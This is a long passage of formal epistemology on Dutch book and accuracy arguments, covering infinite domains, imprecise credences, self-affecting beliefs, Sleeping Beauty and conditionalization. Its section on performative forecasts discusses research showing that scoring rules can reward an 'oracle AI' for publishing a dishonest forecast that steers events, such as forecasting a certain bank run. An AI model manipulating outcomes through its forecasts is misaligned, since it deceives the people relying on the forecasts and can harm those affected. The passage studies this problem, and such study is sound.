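Another common argument for countable additivity is that many theorems about Bayesian learning assume it, including theorems that people with different starting credences come to agree as they share evidence. But *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) constructs probabilities that violate countable additivity and still converge to the truth with probability 1.

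### The price of scoring infinitely many credences

The lottery player's credences are undominated when the score counts one proposition per ticket. Kelley (2020) proved a more general result in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*. When exactly one proposition in a countable list is true, finitely additive credences in the list are undominated under a wide class of additive scores, and all other credences are dominated.

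The proof adds an imaginary world in which no ticket wins, so the player's credences of 0 are perfectly accurate there. As the winning ticket's number increases, the difference between the player's penalty and a coherent rival's approaches the difference in the imaginary world. A rival who does worse than the player in that world therefore also does worse in real worlds where the winning number is high enough.

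But the result changes if the score instead counts the propositions "the winning number is at most 1", "at most 2" and so on, about the same lottery. The player has credence 0 in all of them, since each covers only finitely many tickets. Whichever ticket wins, infinitely many of these propositions are true, so the player's Brier penalty is infinite. Someone who is certain that ticket 5 will win is wrong about only finitely many of them in every world (three if ticket 8 wins), so this person's penalty is always finite and they dominate the player.

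Countable additivity doesn't prevent this. In another of Kelley's examples, an agent has credence 1/√(N + 1) that a number is at least N, for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These credences are countably additive, but their squares sum to infinity, so the penalty is infinite in every world. Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, suggest that such credences about the energy released when two particles collide might match the best physical theory. Yet under the summed Brier score, being certain of an arbitrary value for the energy does better whatever the true value is. This looks like a defect in the score rather than a reason to abandon the theory.

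Kelley and Neth show how general the difficulty is. They consider countable sets of propositions that include every finite set of worlds, and additive scores in which the weights of any infinite set of propositions have an infinite sum. All credences are then weakly dominated (some alternative does at least as well in every world and better in some), except those that assign 1 to a single world. For example, someone who divides their credence equally between tickets 1 and 2 has credence 0.5 in "1 or 3 wins", "1 or 4 wins" and infinitely many similar propositions, so their penalty is infinite whichever ticket wins. Someone certain that ticket 1 will win gets no penalty if it does, and does no worse otherwise.

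Giving later propositions less weight avoids infinite penalties. Sean Walsh proved that if the score multiplies the squared error on the i-th proposition by 1/2ⁱ, coherent credences are undominated and incoherent ones are dominated on any countable set. However, the score then depends on the order in which the propositions are listed. The twentieth proposition gets only about a millionth of the total weight, even if it is the one the agent cares about most.

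The betting argument doesn't have this problem. Nielsen (2022) observes in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains* that de Finetti's theorem already applies to any set of propositions. Any incoherent set of credences contains a finite incoherent part, and a finite Dutch book against that part is also a Dutch book against the whole set.

The difficulty for accuracy arguments is greater still if an agent has a credence in every proposition about infinitely many worlds. Pruss (2022), in *Accuracy, Probabilism and Bayesian Update in Infinite Domains*, showed that no strictly proper measure of inaccuracy then exists. A measure gives each set of credences a list of penalties, one for each world, but there are more coherent sets of credences than such lists. Two different coherent sets must therefore have the same penalty in every world, so neither has a lower expected penalty than the other.

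Nielsen responds by weakening strict propriety. Calculated using any coherent set of credences, that set's expected inaccuracy must be no higher than any other set's and strictly lower than any incoherent set's, but it may tie with another coherent set's. If the measure is also suitably continuous and each coherent set's inaccuracy has an upper limit, then for every incoherent set, some coherent set is more accurate in every world, and no coherent set is even weakly dominated. The theorem covers any number of worlds, but coherence here requires only finite additivity.

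This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the weakened condition already treats incoherent credences as inferior. A measure that gives every coherent set a penalty of 0 and every incoherent set a penalty of 1 satisfies all of Nielsen's conditions, although it does not measure distance from the truth. Less trivial measures exist, but Nielsen found it hard to construct natural ones.

Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, keeps the stronger conditions and accepts that some infinite sets of credences may have no legitimate score. Most questions involve only some of an agent's beliefs, so Kelley compares credences on every part of the set that can be scored. An alternative counts as better if, on at least one such part, it is more accurate in every world, and the original credences don't weakly dominate it on any other part. If the standard argument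 works for finite sets, this rule rejects all incoherent credences and no coherent ones.

A simpler rule would compare only finite parts, but Kelley and Neth object that a whole set of beliefs might be irrational even if each finite part is fine. Kelley later answered that accuracy can't reveal a fault in the whole if the whole has no accuracy score. The finite-parts rule seems the most promising extension, since it doesn't rely on arbitrary weights or a bias towards coherent credences. It also permits the lottery player's credences, as the betting argument does when it allows only finite books.

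### Beliefs that cover a range

Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Adam Elga uses this example in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) to introduce the view that evidence can be too thin to support a single credence, so the right response might be an interval, such as 0.1 to 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general model, which represents an imprecise belief as a set of credence functions, each of which is one way of making the belief precise.

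Peter Walley gave intervals a betting interpretation in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The lower end is the highest price the agent will pay for a contract, and the upper end is the lowest price at which it will sell one. At prices in between, it may do neither. A forecaster with the interval 0.4 to 0.6 for both rain and no rain would pay at most 0.8 for the two contracts and charge at least 1.2, so neither trade loses money.

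For finitely many propositions, an agent avoids sure loss exactly when some coherent set of credences lies within its intervals. The proof closely follows the one for precise credences. A forecaster with the interval 0.6 to 0.7 for both rain and no rain is open to a Dutch book, because they would pay 1.2 for two contracts that together return 1.

The usual betting argument rules out intervals only by assuming that the agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell a given bet. Without that assumption, the threat of sure loss gives no reason to have precise credences.

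Accuracy arguments are less favourable to intervals, because it is hard to score an interval sensibly. One option is to average the Brier penalties at the two ends. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 then has a penalty of 0.26 whether or not the proposition is true, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Another option is to use only the penalty at the end closer to the truth. This lowers the penalty to 0.16, but it also rewards having no opinion, because the interval from 0 to 1 gets a perfect score in every case.

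No other single-number score avoids the problem. Suppose a score gives an interval a penalty of *a* if the proposition is true and *b* if it is false. If *a* is 1 or more, a credence of 0 does at least as well in both cases. Otherwise, let *x* be the precise credence whose Brier penalty is also *a* if the proposition is true. If *b* is at least *x*², then *x* does at least as well as the interval in both cases. If *b* is less than *x*², a credence slightly below *x* does worse than the interval in both cases.

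Either way, strict propriety fails. In the first case, some precise credence has an expected score at least as good as the interval's under every probability in the interval. In the second, the interval dominates a precise credence, even though that credence might match a known chance. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no real-valued score is strictly proper for interval forecasts. For agents who choose cautiously, they did find a strictly proper rule that compares several numbers in order of priority.

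Miriam Schoenfield concludes in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) that someone who cares only about accuracy can't hold that thin evidence requires interval credences, and will have trouble explaining why it permits them. Defenders of intervals can reply that beliefs should also reflect how much evidence supports them. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that accuracy explains every requirement on rational belief.

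### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that betting does count against intervals when offers come in sequence. An agent with the interval 0.1 to 0.8 for a proposition H knows it will receive two offers, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

An agent with a precise credence always accepts at least one of them, because A is favourable below 0.6 and B is favourable above 0.4. For the agent with the interval, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent may refuse any bet that is unfavourable at some credence in its interval, it may refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks that no rational agent would do this. The argument is weaker than a Dutch book in one respect, because the agent loses no money,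 but the agent knew that a better outcome was available.

One reply is that the agent may refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects that after refusing A, the agent faces the same choice about B as someone who was never offered A. If that person may refuse B, it is hard to see why the agent may not refuse it too, since refusing A no longer affects any payoff. Like the Upfront Money Pump, this objection won't persuade someone who thinks rational agents can make a plan and keep to it.

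Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that agents with imprecise beliefs can choose sensibly without them. For example, a cautious agent that ranks options by their lowest expected value can get the $5 by looking ahead. It knows that if it refuses A, it will also refuse B and end up with nothing. It also knows that if it accepts A, it will then accept B, because B replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5.

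This solution works only because the agent knows that the second offer is coming. If B comes as a surprise, the cautious agent refuses both bets, while an agent with a precise credence still accepts at least one. An agent who chose by the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, would not refuse both bets even then, but would bet exactly like someone whose credence is 0.45.

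## Where the verdicts differ: beliefs that affect their own truth and beliefs about one's own location

In the examples so far, the forecaster's credence in rain has no effect on the weather. But some credences affect whether the propositions they concern are true. A jumper who expects to clear a gap is more likely to clear it, and a respected forecast of a bank run can start one. In such cases the most accurate credences can be incoherent or contradict the evidence, and a bettor can sometimes make a sure profit from someone whose credences are coherent.

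### A proposition that is true only if you doubt it

In 2013 Michael Caie described a proposition P that is true exactly when the agent's credence in P is below 0.5. Any credence the agent has in P is at least 0.5 away from P's truth value.

Suppose the agent has credence x in P and y in not-P. If x is below 0.5, P is true and the summed Brier penalty is (1 − x)² + y². Otherwise, P is false and the penalty is x² + (1 − y)². Coherent credences satisfy y = 1 − x, so their lowest penalty is 0.5, when x and y are both 0.5. But P is false when x is 0.5, so raising y to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.25. This is the lowest possible penalty, and only incoherent credences achieve it.

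The dominance theorem still holds here, but it is no longer a useful guide to what to believe. The closest coherent credences to (0.5, 1) are (0.25, 0.75). They lower the penalty from 0.25 to 0.125 if P is false, and from 1.25 to 1.125 if P is true. But an agent who adopted them would make P true, so its penalty would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

In practical decisions too, dominance is a reliable guide only when the choice does not affect which world is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would rather not practise for a driving test. Not practising is worth 15 if they pass and 7 if they fail, while practising is worth 10 if they pass and 2 if they fail. Not practising dominates because it is better in both cases, but this person will pass only by practising, so they will get 10 if they practise and 7 if they don't.

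Whether a bettor can make a Dutch book against Caie's agent depends on which worlds the book has to cover. Suppose the bettor must profit whether P is true or false, with the agent's credences held fixed. Then an agent with credence 0.5 in both P and its negation is safe, but one with credences of 0.5 and 1 would pay 1.5 for two contracts that together return 1.

But the agent's credence determines whether P is true, so a bettor who knows the credence also knows which side will win. If the credence is below 0.5, the bettor buys a contract on P and collects 1. Otherwise, the bettor sells one and owes nothing. Either way the bettor makes at least 0.5, even if the agent is coherent. If the bettor can trade one contract on each of P and not-P, the coherent agent loses 1 in total, because it also sells a contract on not-P for 0.5 and owes 1. The incoherent agent loses only 0.5. An agent that knows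 its own credences could work out that P is false and refuse to buy, but then its prices would no longer match its credences, and the betting argument requires that they match.

The encyclopedia also describes a version without self-reference, in which a mind reader controls whether a proposition A is true. If someone has credence 0.99 in A and 0.005 in not-A, the mind reader makes A true. For anyone else, the mind reader makes A false if their credence in A is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The incoherent pair has a Brier penalty of about 0.0001, while all other credences have a penalty of at least 0.25. A bettor who knows the arrangement also makes the smallest sure profit against someone with the incoherent pair, at most 0.01 per contract, compared with 0.5 or more against anyone else.

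### Epistemic bribes

Hilary Greaves published a different kind of case in the same year. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily needs a credence about each of the eleven children.

If she believes her eyes, each summerhouse child has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credences are then 1 for the child in front of her and 0.5 for each of the others, with a total Brier penalty of 2.5. If she could somehow become certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out. She could be certain of that too, and her total penalty would be 1. In general, the expected penalty is

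(1 − x)² + 10(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which is lowest at x = 0. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, because one plainly false belief buys ten accurate ones.

Emily's credences are coherent whether or not she takes the bribe, so no Dutch book exists against her. But if she takes it, a bettor who can see the child could buy a contract from her for nothing and collect 1. If she believes her eyes instead, that contract costs 1, and the other ten are fair bets. A bettor with the same evidence as Emily can therefore make a sure profit only if she takes the bribe.

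Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that the calculation leaves out most of Emily's beliefs. One omitted claim is that there is a child in front of her if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. The bribe lowers her credence in this claim from 0.5 to 0 and raises its chance from 0.5 to 1. When they score every proposition that can be built from the original eleven using "and", "or" and "not", the bribe raises her average penalty from about 0.25 to 0.5, the worst possible average for coherent credences.

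They concede that other bribes may still lower the expected penalty. Suppose Emily's evidence supports a credence of 0.5 that there is a child in front of her, and lowering her credence to 0.25 would make all ten others come out. Her expected average penalty, counting every compound proposition, would then fall from about 0.25 to about 0.16. Their reply doesn't help with Caie's P either, because the only propositions to add are a tautology and a contradiction, and the agent can already have the right credences in those.

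### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, argue that these cases conflate being in a state of belief with bringing that state about. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good if they make the world match our desires, but beliefs are good if they match the world as it is.

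If Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is a good action. But it leaves her in a bad state, because she would know that a credence of 1 that there is a child in front of her fits the world better than her credence of 0. Konek and Levinstein hold that epistemic rationality concerns the state rather than the action.

Two more of Greaves's cases show how the evaluations can differ. Bob's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his credence that he will succeed. Adopting credence x has an expected penalty of x(1 − x), so certainty of success and certainty of failure are best when judged as actions. Judged as states, all his possible credences are equally acceptable, because each matches the chance it produces. Alice's boss dislikes confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will be promoted. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the resulting chance, and adopting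 it is also the best action.

Betting gives the same verdicts as their evaluation of states in all three cases. A bettor who knows the arrangement has no expected profit against Emily if she believes what she sees, against Bob at any credence, or against Alice at 0.5. Against Alice at 0.8, the bettor would sell her contracts on her promotion for 0.8 when they are worth 0.2. This agreement makes sense because the bettor also looks for a mismatch between the agent's credences and the world as it is, given those credences.

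Konek and Levinstein say that their treatment extends to Caie's concerns, but it helps less there. If the agent has credence 0.5 in P, P is false and a credence of 0 would fit better. But at 0, P is true and a credence of 1 would fit better, and at 1, P is false again. An agent that knows its own credences can always see that a different credence in P would be more accurate. The distinction explains why dominance reasoning might still apply to states of belief, but it doesn't identify a satisfactory credence in P.

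According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joyce and Pettigrew instead accept that only the incoherent credences are rational in the mind reader's case. They limit the accuracy argument to propositions that the agent's credences don't influence. Joyce also requires that a choice still look best supposing the agent has made it. Caie and Selim Berker conclude that the accuracy argument fails.

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is less sure that bribes and required incoherence refute the view that people should adopt whatever credences they expect to be most accurate, because a simple theory can have surprising consequences and still be true. He also objects that people often can't conceive of all the ways in which their credences might affect their accuracy, so they have no well-defined expectations to compare. In such cases, he argues, the view permits every set of credences, forbids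 every set or gives no verdict.

The restricted argument still covers most everyday beliefs, such as beliefs about rain, because holding them does not affect whether they are true. But it no longer supports probabilism as a claim about all rational credences. It also excludes many forecasts that people publish to influence decisions.

### Forecasts that influence events

A forecast is performative if it affects the probability of what it predicts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper scores can reward experts for manipulating yes-or-no events through their forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the problem more generally. One of their concerns is "oracle AI", proposed as a safe design in which an AI system makes predictions but pursues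 no goals of its own.

Let p be the published probability of an event and f(p) the event's actual probability once the forecast is public. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. As in the earlier calculation for strict propriety, the expected Brier penalty is the sum of two terms:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, but a forecaster who influences the event can reduce it by making the event almost certain or almost impossible, and may accept some error to do so.

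Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond to the forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, but the best forecast under the Brier score is that a run is certain. Forecasting certainty raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. The score therefore favors an inaccurate forecast that probably destroys the bank over the honest 10% forecast, which would probably have saved it.

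Changing the score doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest and some dishonest forecast scores better. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and the exact form of that influence is random, then under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is honest with probability zero, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

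For yes-or-no events, they found scores that keep the best forecast as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit. They prove that any score with this guarantee must penalize the same misreport vastly more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no proper score gives such a guarantee.

They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to an error of about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no event.

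These forecasts are all coherent, because the setting requires the probabilities of the outcomes to sum to 1. The score fails here by rewarding dishonesty, as it does for Emily. A score could also reward incoherence, as in Caie's case, if the forecaster gave separate probabilities for an event and its negation.

Bettors have different incentives. If the newspaper's AI system also bought and sold contracts at its forecast price, a bettor could sell it contracts on a run at a price of 1 when they are worth 0.946. The bettor isn't guaranteed a profit, so this isn't a Dutch book, but honest forecasts would give the bettor no expected profit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in a market model settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. A small trader can't do much to steer events and gains mainly by correcting the price. But this process doesn't favour the 10% forecast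 over the 90% one.

The same is true of some learning procedures. If each update adjusts the forecast as though the event's probability were fixed, repeated updates tend towards an honest forecast under suitable conditions. Which honest forecast they reach depends on the starting point, not on how predictable the event would be under each forecast.

A fixed point always exists if f is continuous, but Caie's P makes the probability jump from 1 to 0 at a credence of 0.5. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a practical counterpart. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 0.5, and distancing prevents the cases, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. The solution is to make two conditional forecasts, a probability of 1 without distancing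 and 0 with it, which are both correct whatever the policymakers do.

Conditional forecasts make honesty possible, but ordinary proper scores may still not reward it. Only the forecast for the chosen policy is scored, so a forecaster can gain by steering policymakers towards the policy with the most predictable result. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result and propose two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's own goals and adds a small proper score. The other bases the score on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces, which removes the reward for predictability. For a yes-or-no event, this estimate needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, so it won't work for a single bank run.

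*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring several forecasters against each other, so that what one gains another loses. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable if that helps all of them equally. Yiling Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed requiring the decision-maker to choose at random, with each available action having some chance of being chosen. That gives forecasters a reason to be honest about all the actions, but the decision-maker must occasionally take a bad one.

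### Sleeping Beauty

Another disagreement arises when people don't know where they are in time. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

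The two usual answers are 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake up, and 1/3, because a long series of experiments would have twice as many tails wakings as heads wakings. Both answers are coherent, so probabilism doesn't rule out either.

Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton pointed out in 2005 that the accuracy standard gives either answer, depending on how it combines the wakings. Suppose Beauty has credence x in heads whenever she wakes. Her penalty is (1 − x)² once if the coin lands heads, and x² twice if it lands tails. The expected total penalty is

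½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²),

which is lowest at x = 1/3. If we instead average the penalties within each experiment, the two tails wakings count as one. The expected penalty is then ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is lowest at x = 1/2.

Strict propriety doesn't help Beauty choose between these methods. Whether she wakes with credence 1/2 or 1/3, she expects her own credence to be the most accurate one she could have at that moment. The methods differ in how much weight they give a second waking, and a measure of the accuracy of one set of credences at one time doesn't settle what that weight should be.

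Gains and losses from separate bets add up, and Christopher Hitchcock used this in 2004 to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. Suppose her credence is instead 1/2 both on Sunday and when she wakes. On Sunday, a bettor offers her a bet that wins 3 on tails and loses 3 on heads. At each waking, the bettor offers a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 2 on tails. She considers every bet fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses 3 and wins 2, for a net loss of 1. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, so she wins 3 and loses 2 twice, which is also a net loss of 1.

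One objection is that the bettor exploits knowledge of how often Beauty wakes. Hitchcock answered by having the bettor sleep and wake when Beauty does. The bettor can then offer the same bet at every waking without knowing which day it is.

But this book works only if Beauty evaluates each waking bet by itself. R. A. Briggs showed in 2010 that whether she does depends on her decision theory. Under causal decision theory, she evaluates an action by its effects. Accepting a bet on one day doesn't cause her to accept it on the other, so with credence 1/2 she considers the waking bet fair. Under evidential decision theory, she evaluates an action by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that she takes it. Since her situation is the same at every waking, accepting now is strong evidence that she accepts both times if the coin landed tails. With credence 1/2, she therefore expects ½(2) −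 ½(4) = −1 and refuses.

With credence 1/3 in heads, the results are reversed. A causal Beauty is safe from a sure loss, but an evidential Beauty counts the double bet on tails twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff. At each waking she considers a bet fair if it loses 4 on heads and wins 1 on tails, because she expects to win it at both wakings on tails and −4(1/3) + 2(2/3) = 0. If she also takes a Sunday bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 3 on tails, she again loses 1 either way.

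The table gives the price at which each version of Beauty would trade a contract that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, assuming she can trade one each time she wakes.

| Credence in heads on waking | Decision theory | Price of the contract | Open to a Dutch book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | Yes |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/3 | No |
| 1/3 | Causal | 1/3 | No |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 1/5 | Yes |

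Both safe versions of Beauty trade at 1/3, the price at which the contracts break even on average. The betting argument therefore determines the price she should pay, but inferring her credence from that price requires a decision theory. The accuracy argument evaluates her credence directly, but it requires a reason to choose between counting wakings and counting experiments.

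## Changing beliefs on new evidence

The laws of probability constrain an agent's credences at one time, but they don't determine how the credences should change. For that, Bayesian epistemology has a separate rule called conditionalization. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, should adopt its old credence in each proposition A conditional on E:

new credence in A = old credence in "A and E" ÷ old credence in E.

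Suppose a forecaster is about to look at a barometer and has these credences:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Barometer not falling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The forecaster's credence in rain is 0.4. Under conditionalization, it should rise to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 if the barometer is falling and drop to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 if it isn't. A forecaster who stays at 0.4 whatever the barometer shows can still have coherent credences before and after looking, so any fault must be in how the two sets of credences relate.

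### Bets before and after the evidence

David Lewis devised a betting strategy against people who plan to update in some other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Before the stubborn forecaster looks at the barometer, the bettor sells them three contracts at prices the forecaster considers fair.

1. The first pays 1 if the barometer is falling and it rains. It costs 0.3.
2. The second pays 0.6 if the barometer isn't falling. It costs 0.3.
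3. The third pays 0.2 if the barometer is falling. It costs 0.1.

The forecaster has now paid 0.7. If the barometer isn't falling, only the second contract pays, and the forecaster loses 0.1. If it is falling, the third contract pays 0.2, and the bettor buys a contract on rain from the forecaster for 0.4, the forecaster's new fair price. That contract cancels the first one whether or not it rains. The forecaster has received 0.6 in total and again loses 0.1.

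The first two contracts together amount to buying a contract on rain for 0.6, with a refund if the barometer isn't falling. If it is falling, the bettor buys the contract back for 0.4. The third contract spreads the bettor's profit over both readings. The sure loss is the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one, multiplied by the credence in the evidence. Here it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the planned credence is too high instead, the bettor reverses every trade.

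Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987: if a coherent agent conditionalizes, no series of bets it considers fair can guarantee it a loss. The reason is the same as for a coherent agent who bets only once. The later bets also have an expected gain of zero by the agent's original credences, so the bets together can't add up to a certain loss.

The strategy only works if the bettor knows the forecaster's plan in advance. A bettor who sells the first three contracts is counting on the forecaster's later price being too low. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if the forecaster has no plan and might end up at 0.4 or at 0.8, no strategy guarantees a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument at most rules out planning to violate conditionalization, not violating it without having planned to.

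### The accuracy of a plan

The first accuracy argument for conditionalization also evaluates plans. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy. If the forecaster plans to adopt credence x in rain when the barometer is falling and y when it isn't, the expected Brier penalty is

0.5[(x − 0.6)² + 0.24] + 0.5[(y − 0.2)² + 0.16].

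The expected penalty is lowest at x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, where it equals 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the stubborn plan. The same reasoning works for every strictly proper score, because the credences conditional on each reading have the best expected score given that reading.

Peter Brown had proved a practical counterpart in 1976. Planning to conditionalize maximizes the expected utility of an agent's eventual choice, whatever options the agent will face after the evidence arrives. The agent expects any other plan to do worse for some set of options. The two results are closely related because a proper score is an average of losses from decisions.

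Both results use the agent's initial credences to judge the plans. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, object that this shows only that the agent should consider other plans unwise. Buying a lottery ticket is also unwise without being inconsistent. They therefore look for plans that do worse in every world. They score the initial credences and the plan together, adding the penalty for the initial credences to the penalty for the credences the agent later adopts. They prove two main results for continuous, additive and strictly proper scores.

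- If a strategy's plan does not conditionalize on its initial credences, some coherent and conditionalizing strategy has a lower total penalty in every world.
- If a strategy is coherent and conditionalizing, no alternative does at least as well in every world and better in some.

This small example uses only three of the stubborn forecaster's credences: 0.5 that the barometer is falling, 0.3 that it is falling and it will rain, and a planned 0.4 in rain if it is falling. An alternative strategy has 0.53 and 0.24 for the first two, and sets the planned credence to 0.24 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.453.

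| World | Stubborn strategy's Brier penalty | Alternative's Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, rain | 1.100 | 1.098 |
| Falling, no rain | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Not falling | 0.340 | 0.339 |

The proof adapts the geometry of the earlier dominance theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs write each strategy as a list of numbers, with the initial credences first and then the credences planned for each possible piece of evidence. For each world, they construct a target list by replacing the initial credences, and the credences the agent would adopt in that world, with the truth values. They copy the remaining entries from the strategy, since the agent would not use them in that world. A coherent strategy conditionalizes exactly when its list is a weighted average of these targets. If it isn't, the closest weighted average is nearer to every target. Under the Brier score, the original list's squared distance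 to a target equals the original strategy's penalty in that world, while the new list's squared distance is at least as large as the new strategy's penalty. The new strategy therefore has a lower penalty in every world.

The alternative in the table also changes the initial credences, and it moves to 0.453 instead of 0.6. So the theorem shows that the starting credences and the plan don't fit together, but not that someone who started with the forecaster's credences must now have credence 0.6 in rain. Pettigrew and Briggs give the analogy of a person who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. Doing neither would have been better whatever happened, but changing one's mind isn't irrational.

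The theorem also assumes that inaccuracies at different times can be added together. This assumption plays a similar role to the package principle in the betting argument, and someone who cares only about being accurate now can reject it. Greaves and Wallace's argument doesn't need it, but does need a further assumption to get from a plan to an actual change of belief. Once the barometer reading is in, the forecaster has evidence that the old credences didn't reflect, and it isn't obvious why the forecaster should still use those credences to settle what to believe. One answer is that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened, but this doesn't apply to someone who never made a plan.

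### When the evidence doesn't divide the possibilities

A barometer reading divides the possibilities into exclusive cases, and the forecaster will learn which one is true. In other situations, the propositions someone might learn can overlap. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and a host who knows where it is will open door 2 or door 3, whichever is empty, choosing at random if both are. A contestant will learn either that the prize isn't behind door 2 or that it isn't behind door 3, and both propositions are true if the prize is behind door 1.

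If the host opens door 3 and the contestant conditionalizes on "the prize isn't behind door 3", their credence in door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same rise would have happened if the host had opened door 2, so a bettor can buy a contract on door 1 from the contestant for 1/3 beforehand and sell it back for 1/2 afterwards, for a sure profit of 1/6. The contestant's expected Brier penalty for door 1 is also higher at 1/2 (0.25) than at 1/3 (0.22). Both arguments therefore count against conditionalizing on "the prize isn't behind door 3", which overlaps with "the prize isn't behind door 2". They favour conditionalizing on "the host opened door 3", which leaves the credence in door 1 at 1/3.

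Miriam Schoenfield generalized the point about accuracy in 2017. She showed that the plan that maximizes expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having learned E, which matches conditionalizing on E only if the agent is sure in advance that they will learn E exactly when E is true. This plan is easy for the contestant to follow, but harder for someone who can't tell exactly what they have learned, such as a person reading a distant clock.

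The betting strategy also assumes that the agent doesn't become certain of something false. If the stubborn forecaster misreads a steady barometer as falling and sells the bettor a contract on rain for 0.4, the forecaster makes a profit of 0.3 on a dry day.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that change a credence without making anything certain. Suppose the forecaster glimpses the barometer in poor light and becomes 80% confident that it is falling. The credence in rain stays at 0.6 given a falling barometer and 0.2 otherwise, so the new overall credence in rain is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Armendt showed in 1980 that a bettor can exploit anyone whose updating rule conflicts with Jeffrey's, and Skyrms proved the converse. As before, the exploitation requires that the agent adopted the conflicting rule in advance.

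### Expecting to forget or to reason badly

An agent who plans to conditionalize on exclusive pieces of evidence can't expect its credences to move in a particular direction. The forecaster thinks each reading equally likely, so the expected future credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the present credence. In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a related requirement, the reflection principle: your present credence in A, supposing that your future credence in A will be r, should also be r. He showed that a bettor can exploit anyone who violates it, with much the same series of bets that Lewis used.

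William Talbott's counterexample to the reflection principle is a person who had spaghetti for dinner last night and is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, so she expects that in a year, having forgotten this meal, she will have credence 0.1 that she ate it. The principle requires her to have that same credence today, on the supposition that she will have it later, which would mean ignoring her memory of the meal.

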